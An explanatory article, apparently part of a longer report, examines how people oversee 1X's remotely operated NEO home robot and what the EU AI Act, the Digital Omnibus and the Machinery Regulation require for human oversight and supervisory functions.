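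During such a session, the operator replaces both the planner and the fast policy for handling objects, so there is no handoff message to check and the operator's judgement is the main safeguard. A person can recognise the danger of a medicine bottle beside a baby, but network delay slows their reactions, and they see only what the cameras show. Each operator can also control only one robot at a time, so this takes more staff than having operators answer occasional questions.

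1X limits what can go wrong by not allowing NEO to pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The other protections mainly concern privacy. Компьютерра reports that an operator can connect only with the owner's permission and at the agreed time, that owners can have people blurred in the video and put rooms off limits, and that a ring of light on the robot's head shows when a session is under way.

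An operator can still see a blurred person as a shape, but may find it hard to tell whether the person's fingers are on the edge of a shelf. Someone in the room would have a much better view, so they need a way to stop the robot without going through the operator.

1X also uses the sessions to train NEO to do more by itself. If the training works, operators will have less to do and will be watching a robot that is usually right, which is when people are slowest to notice a mistake.

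### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The system must also help them stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much, so routine approval is a legal concern as well as a practical one.

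These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Omnibus moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that would have applied Article 14 to it directly. The European Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until it does, the exact form of the oversight duty for robots is unknown.

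The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, contains its own oversight duty. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must have a *supervisory function* that sends information to a remote supervisor. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and where, and the machine must alert them to present or imminent dangers. They may use the function only to stop the machine, restart it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate unless the function is active.

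This is closer to Waymo's arrangement than to 1X's, since the supervisor can intervene but doesn't do the work. The duty to alert the supervisor is the hardest to meet, because a robot can't report a hand that its cameras don't show. Losing the network connection also becomes a safety event, because the robot then has to stop.

It is less clear which rules cover a humanoid sold for housework, because the Machinery Regulation excludes some household appliances that fall under other EU product laws.

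The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience or automation don't qualify. A planner that decides which mug goes on which shelf would probably not have a safety function, even though a bad decision could hurt someone. A feature that stops the robot when a person comes near would have one if the provider sells it as protection, but perhaps not if the provider describes it as a convenience.
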